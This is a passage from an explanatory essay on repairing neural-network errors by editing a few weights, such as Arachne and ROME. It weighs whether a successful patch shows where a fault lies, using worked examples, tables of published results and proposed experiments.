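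These success rates don't carry over to other kinds of networks. ROME can use a subject's name as a key because nearly every rewording shares it, but no single feature marks all the cats that a classifier mistakes for dogs. Correcting the label of a photograph also has no logical consequences, though correcting a controller's output can. For example, if a network that advises aircraft should treat mirror-image encounters alike, correcting its advice for an intruder on the left implies a correction for one on the right, which a patch could easily miss.

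It is also unclear whether the choice of layer matters as little in small networks as it does in language models. Every layer of a language model adds to the same running state, which may be why an edit in one layer can override the others. In a plain classifier, each layer replaces the output of the one before, so an early layer may be able to make corrections that the last layer can't, as in the earlier example with three activations.

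## What can a patch show about where a fault lies?

A working patch shows that changing the chosen weights is enough to remove a failure, but not that those weights produced it, even if a ranking had pointed to them. In one sense the weights did cause the failure, because it would not have occurred if they had held their new values and everything else had stayed the same. But that is equally true of any other set of weights whose change would have removed it. Hase and colleagues make the related point that a successful edit at a suspected location in a language model doesn't show whether an edit elsewhere would have worked too.

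### A patch in the wrong place can work perfectly

In an invented example, a neuron takes a measurement $e$ of how pointed an animal's ears are and multiplies it by an incoming weight of 1. The "cat" score is twice the result, and the "dog" score is always 3. An animal with $e = 2$ gets a "cat" score of 4, so the network predicts "cat". Someone then damages the network by halving the incoming weight to 0.5. The "cat" score falls to 2, and the network predicts "dog".

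Restoring the damaged weight to 1 repairs the network. So does leaving it at 0.5 and doubling the next weight from 2 to 4. In a ReLU network, for any incoming weight $w$, outgoing weight $v$ and positive number $c$,

$$v\,\max(0,\,w e) = \frac{v}{c}\,\max(0,\,c\,w e)$$

Here $w$ is 1, $v$ is 2 and $c$ is 0.5. The two repaired networks give the same output on every input, so they have the same repair rate on unseen failures and the same break rate. Testing the outputs therefore cannot show which weight was damaged. The patch to the undamaged weight generalizes perfectly.

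Compensation is rarely so complete. If the neuron also feeds a "fox" score, doubling its weight to "cat" leaves its contribution to "fox" at half the proper size, and the network still misclassifies some foxes. A patch at the source would correct those errors too. The range of failures a patch corrects is therefore some evidence of where the fault was, but testing only the targeted failure type can't reveal that range.

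The 2019 Arachne experiments probably contain a real case of compensation. Sohn and colleagues stopped training their CIFAR-10 classifier early, at 85% accuracy on the training images, to get a good supply of failures. The early stop caused the extra failures, and it affected every weight that training was still adjusting. Yet patches to about five last-layer weights removed more than a quarter of the cats-as-dogs errors on the training images. Some of those errors might have remained after full training, so we can't tell how many of the corrected ones came from the early stop.

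### Several places can work equally well

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether a successful repair shows where a fault lies. They used Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention units called heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. They wanted to change how truthfully it answered 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

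Earlier researchers had traced truthfulness to 16 attention heads. They trained a simple classifier on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, and picked the 16 heads whose classifiers did best. Adding a fixed adjustment to those heads' outputs made the model more truthful. When Wang and Veitch tried the same kind of adjustment on random sets of 16 heads, it did much worse and often had no noticeable effect.

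This is weaker evidence that the 16 heads are special than it looks. The adjustment came from the same measurements that had selected the heads, so a head that ranked low probably also got a poor adjustment. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, by raising the probability of true answers relative to false ones. Editing the 16 selected heads then worked about as well as fine-tuning attention weights throughout the model, but editing the same random sets as before often worked just as well.

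They then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five matched the full fine-tuning. The classifier had not done well on any of the five. If the same fraction held across the model, about 200 heads would each be enough alone, though a sample of 24 gives only a rough estimate.

The edits are only partly local. Each one changes the model only through the chosen heads, but its strength depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, which may supply information that the chosen heads lack. The result also concerns one broad behaviour in one language model, and may not hold for a classifier that confuses two kinds of animal. Still, it shows that an edit to a single head can work about as well as fine-tuning the whole model even when the behaviour is not located in that head.

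### A failed patch doesn't show that the fault is distributed

A local patch can overfit even when the fault is local, for example because the repairer has too few failing inputs. In the earlier example with one damaged weight, a patch to an intact weight corrected the only failing cat the repairer had but didn't generalize. A second failing cat would have shown that the patch was wrong. Sohn and colleagues suspect a similar problem in their traffic-sign results, where most failure types had so few examples that the patches may have been overfitted or close to random.

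The search for new weight values may also be too weak. Retraining the weights that Arachne had selected almost never changed the number of targeted errors, but differential evolution corrected many of those errors by changing the same weights. Someone who had tried only retraining might have concluded that Arachne had selected the wrong weights. Wang and Veitch's random heads looked irrelevant for the same reason until they were edited with a better method.

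Changing more weights can even make a repair worse. When Sun and colleagues varied the number of neurons that SHARPEN could change on one backdoor task, the combined score for removing the backdoor and keeping accuracy peaked at 20 neurons and then declined. The larger sets included those 20 neurons, so they allowed every patch that the smaller set allowed. The decline must therefore come from the search, as Sun and colleagues suggest, or from overfitting.

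Finally, the information needed for a correct repair may not reach the weights that can be edited. Suppose that an early neuron should detect whiskers, but one wrong constant keeps its output at zero on every image. The fault is confined to that constant, but a patch to the last layer still can't use whiskers to separate cats from dogs. It has to rely on other features, and may well make the network misclassify some dogs it used to get right. The 2019 version of Arachne edited only the last layer, and Sohn and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too restrictive.

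### What the two hypotheses predict

The localized and distributed hypotheses make different predictions if the repairer has enough failures to work from, a good search method and access to the right layers.

| Observation | If the fault is localized | If the fault is distributed | Observed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair of unseen failures of the same type | Nearly as high as for seen failures | Partial, with a clear drop from seen to unseen | Often high in image classifiers |
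| Damage to correct inputs | Little | More damage as the repair rate rises | Often heavy when the repair rate is high |
| Separate sets of weights each succeed | Only sets that contain the faulty weights or can compensate for them | Many sets succeed, at least in part | Yes in language models, and on given failures in one image classifier |
| Random weights matched for influence | Much worse than the top-ranked weights | About as good as the top-ranked weights | Not tested |
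| Number of weights needed as failures of one type are added | Levels off at a small number | Keeps rising | Not tested |

The results for cats classified as dogs match one prediction from each hypothesis. Arachne's patches corrected almost as many unseen failures as seen ones, but they also caused many dogs that had been classified correctly to be misclassified. Moving the boundary between the classes would have both effects wherever the fault lay, so a high repair rate on unseen failures supports the localized hypothesis only if the patch also causes few new errors. RepTran came closer to meeting both conditions, but even its break rate of 0.8% on single failure types would mean about 70 newly misclassified images out of 9,000, more than the number of failures supplied to any of its repairs.

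The evidence on separate sets of weights favours the distributed hypothesis, or at least counts against a unique location. It includes Wang and Veitch's results on heads and Hase and colleagues' finding that ROME could insert most facts at nearly every layer they tried. Sotoudeh and Thakur made complete repairs to a photograph classifier at seven different layers, but this is weaker evidence because a whole layer can fit almost any list of failures and they had no unseen failures of the same kind to test.

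Nobody seems to have run the last test in the table, but it would be simple. The experimenter would repair the network on 10, 20, 40 and 80 cats classified as dogs, and each time find the fewest weights whose repair corrects, say, 70% of unseen cats at a fixed break rate. The test uses unseen cats because a larger set of given cats could take more weights to fit merely because it is larger. If ten weights were enough throughout, those weights would have captured something that the failures share. RepTran's experiments varied the number of weights but not the number of failures. The modified Arachne did far better with hundreds of weights than with 11, so if the number needed levels off for those failures, it probably does so well above 11.

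### The weights that Arachne chose in 30 runs

Sohn and colleagues counted how often the 2019 version of Arachne chose the same weights. Each run used five failing training images, either all of one type or of any type. The table shows the results over 30 runs. The numbers of selections were calculated from the published averages.

| Failures | Weights chosen per run | Selections in 30 runs | Different weights chosen |
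|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cats classified as dogs | 5.43 | 163 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, random mix | 5.60 | 168 | 145 |
| Fashion-MNIST, shirts classified as T-shirts | 4.97 | 149 | 52 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random mix | 4.57 | 137 | 101 |
| Traffic signs, most frequent type | 4.47 | 134 | 72 |
| Traffic signs, random mix | 5.37 | 161 | 150 |

If Arachne had picked weights at random from the 40,960 in the CIFAR-10 classifier's last layer, almost all of its 163 selections would have been different weights. Sohn and colleagues conclude from the overlap among its actual selections that their localization works on single failure types. They had also expected a random mix of failures to require more weights per run, but the averages barely differ. Those averages are weak evidence of how many weights a repair needs, because the ranking sets the number before the search for a patch begins.

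The overlap is real, but a localized fault should have produced much more of it. If the same five weights made the network mistake cats for dogs, and the ranking could find them, the 30 runs together would have chosen about five distinct weights instead of 86. At most two weights could have appeared in all 30 runs, because three would use up 90 of the 163 selections and leave only 73 for the other 83 weights. Yet 24 of the runs corrected at least one of their five misclassified cats without causing an error on any of the 200 correctly classified images that guided the search. Many different small sets of weights could evidently correct some of these failures, though each run also had its own five cats to correct.

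This doesn't prove that the failure is distributed, because the ranking may be too noisy. In this version, the ranking is based on only five failing images, so all the variation between runs comes from which images are chosen. A fixed set of faulty weights could rank just below the cutoff in many runs.

The overlap that did occur may also have little to do with the fault. When the network confidently labels a cat as a dog, the errors in its predicted probabilities are large mainly for those two classes, so the gradient is largest for the weights that connect them to the most active neurons. Choosing at random among the weights for those two classes would still give about 161 different weights, so the ranking must also select weights from the same neurons repeatedly. This would happen if pictures of cats tend to activate the same neurons, whether or not the network classifies them correctly.

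The difference between the single type and the random mix has a similar explanation. If the ranking always returned to the same 20 neurons, failures of one type would mainly involve the 40 weights that connect those neurons to two classes, while a mix of all ten classes could involve 200. Ranking the weights on correctly classified cats would be a useful control. If those runs overlapped just as much, the figure of 86 would reflect something about pictures of cats in general, not why the network gets some of them wrong.

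### Planted faults

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by planting a fault and checking whether the ranking finds it. Sohn and colleagues planted one in a single weight, because testing localization requires a known location and ordinary failures don't provide one. Arachne's ranking usually placed that weight near the top. This shows that the ranking can find a
local fault, but not that ordinary faults are local.

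A backdoor is a more realistic fault because it comes from training. Sun and colleagues took networks already trained for 100 passes through the data and trained them for ten more, with triggered images added to the training set. The cause is known, but the extra training could have changed any weight, so the fault's location is not. SHARPEN uses the clean network to locate the fault, but no such network is available for ordinary failures.

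Backdoors should also be easier to remove without reducing accuracy on ordinary images. Those images don't contain the trigger, so a network can learn to ignore it and still classify them correctly. By contrast, a network that mistakes a cat for a dog is probably responding to fur, ears or a snout, which it also uses to recognize real dogs.

Tests with planted faults would be more informative if researchers planted distributed faults as well as local ones. They could add small amounts of noise to every weight until as many predictions changed as in the single-weight test, then try to repair both networks by changing ten weights. If the repairs generalized equally well, a successful repair of a natural failure would be no evidence of whether its fault was local or distributed. The 2019 experiments came close to this test with early stopping, but they had no matching local fault for comparison.

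### Is a misclassification a fault at all?

The word "fault" may be misleading. In the 2023 version of their paper, Sohn and colleagues distinguish human mistakes in designing a network, such as choosing the wrong kind of layer, from the misclassifications that Arachne targets. They note that such misclassifications are to be expected given the nature of machine learning, and they leave open whether these count as faults.

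There is a mathematical reason to share their doubt. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss. If it reaches a minimum, a tiny change to any weight $w$ leaves that total the same, so

$$\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{failing}} \frac{\partial\,\text{loss}(x)}{\partial w} = -\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{correct}} \frac{\partial\,\text{loss}(x)}{\partial w}$$

At a minimum of the training loss, any small change to any weight that lowers the loss on the failing images raises it by the same amount on the correct ones. No weight is therefore wrong by the standard used in training, and the misclassified cats result from a trade-off with getting other images right. Real training usually stops short of a minimum, and this trade-off applies to the loss on training images, not to the number of errors on new ones. Still, it would help explain why patches that fix errors on cats so often cause errors on dogs.

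On this view, the underlying cause is in the data or the architecture. Sohn and colleagues attribute their face classifier's errors on women to the shortage of women in the photographs, and they don't expect Arachne to help a network with an unsuitable architecture. In *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024) look for faults at this level, such as a wrong learning rate, loss function or number of layers. They tested four tools on networks with known faults, some from developers' bug reports and some that a program had inserted.

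Even at this level, a fault often has no single location. Humbatova and colleagues searched for other changes that worked at least as well as the known fix, training each candidate ten times to average out chance. The best average recall (the share of the correct changes that a tool identified) was 0.31 when they counted only the known fix as correct, and 0.61 when they also accepted the alternatives. Accepting more answers tends to raise any tool's score, but the existence of the alternatives is enough to show that a successful fix doesn't identify what went wrong.

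An error caused by the training data may still be localized in the network. Knowing why the weights have their values doesn't show which of them carry the error. Poisoned images cause a backdoor, for example, but a few neurons may carry it. The same could be true of the errors of a network trained on too few photographs of women.

### Repairing without a diagnosis

People who defend local repair can accept all of this, because a hot fix can be useful without identifying the cause of an error. If a network makes a dangerous error, its maintainers need to stop it quickly, and they may not have the data or the time to retrain. They can judge a patch by how many such errors it corrects and what it breaks. Sohn and colleagues described Arachne from the start as a way to trade one behaviour against another until proper retraining is possible. They wrote that a patch changes the network by "shifting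 its internal priority, rather than via learning". On this view, damage to another class results from a deliberate trade-off and doesn't show that the repairer misdiagnosed anything.

This is a good defence of hot fixes, but it means giving up one reason to trust them. If a patch removed the source of a failure, we could expect it to correct every failure from that source, including ones unlike any the repairer tested. Without the claim that the patch removed the source, the evidence for it extends only to inputs similar to the held-out ones. The ranking also has to be justified by showing that the weights it selects produce better repairs than other weights would for the same amount of damage.

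Hot fixes can also add up to a substantial loss of accuracy. In another 2019 experiment, Sohn and colleagues took a fully trained CIFAR-10 classifier and tried to repair 20 failures one after another, keeping each successful patch. Fifteen attempts succeeded, and none of those patches caused an error on the 200 correctly classified images that guided the search. But accuracy on 5,000 held-out images fell from 72.3% to 70.0%, or about 115 fewer correct classifications.

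Individual patches differed a good deal in their effect on accuracy. One that corrected a horse classified as a car also corrected more than 30 held-out images and raised accuracy by 0.28 percentage points, though it made the network worse at recognizing deer. Another corrected a deer classified as a bird but lowered accuracy by 0.64 points. The maintainers can choose between these patches without knowing what caused either error, but they need far more than 200 correct images to test them on.
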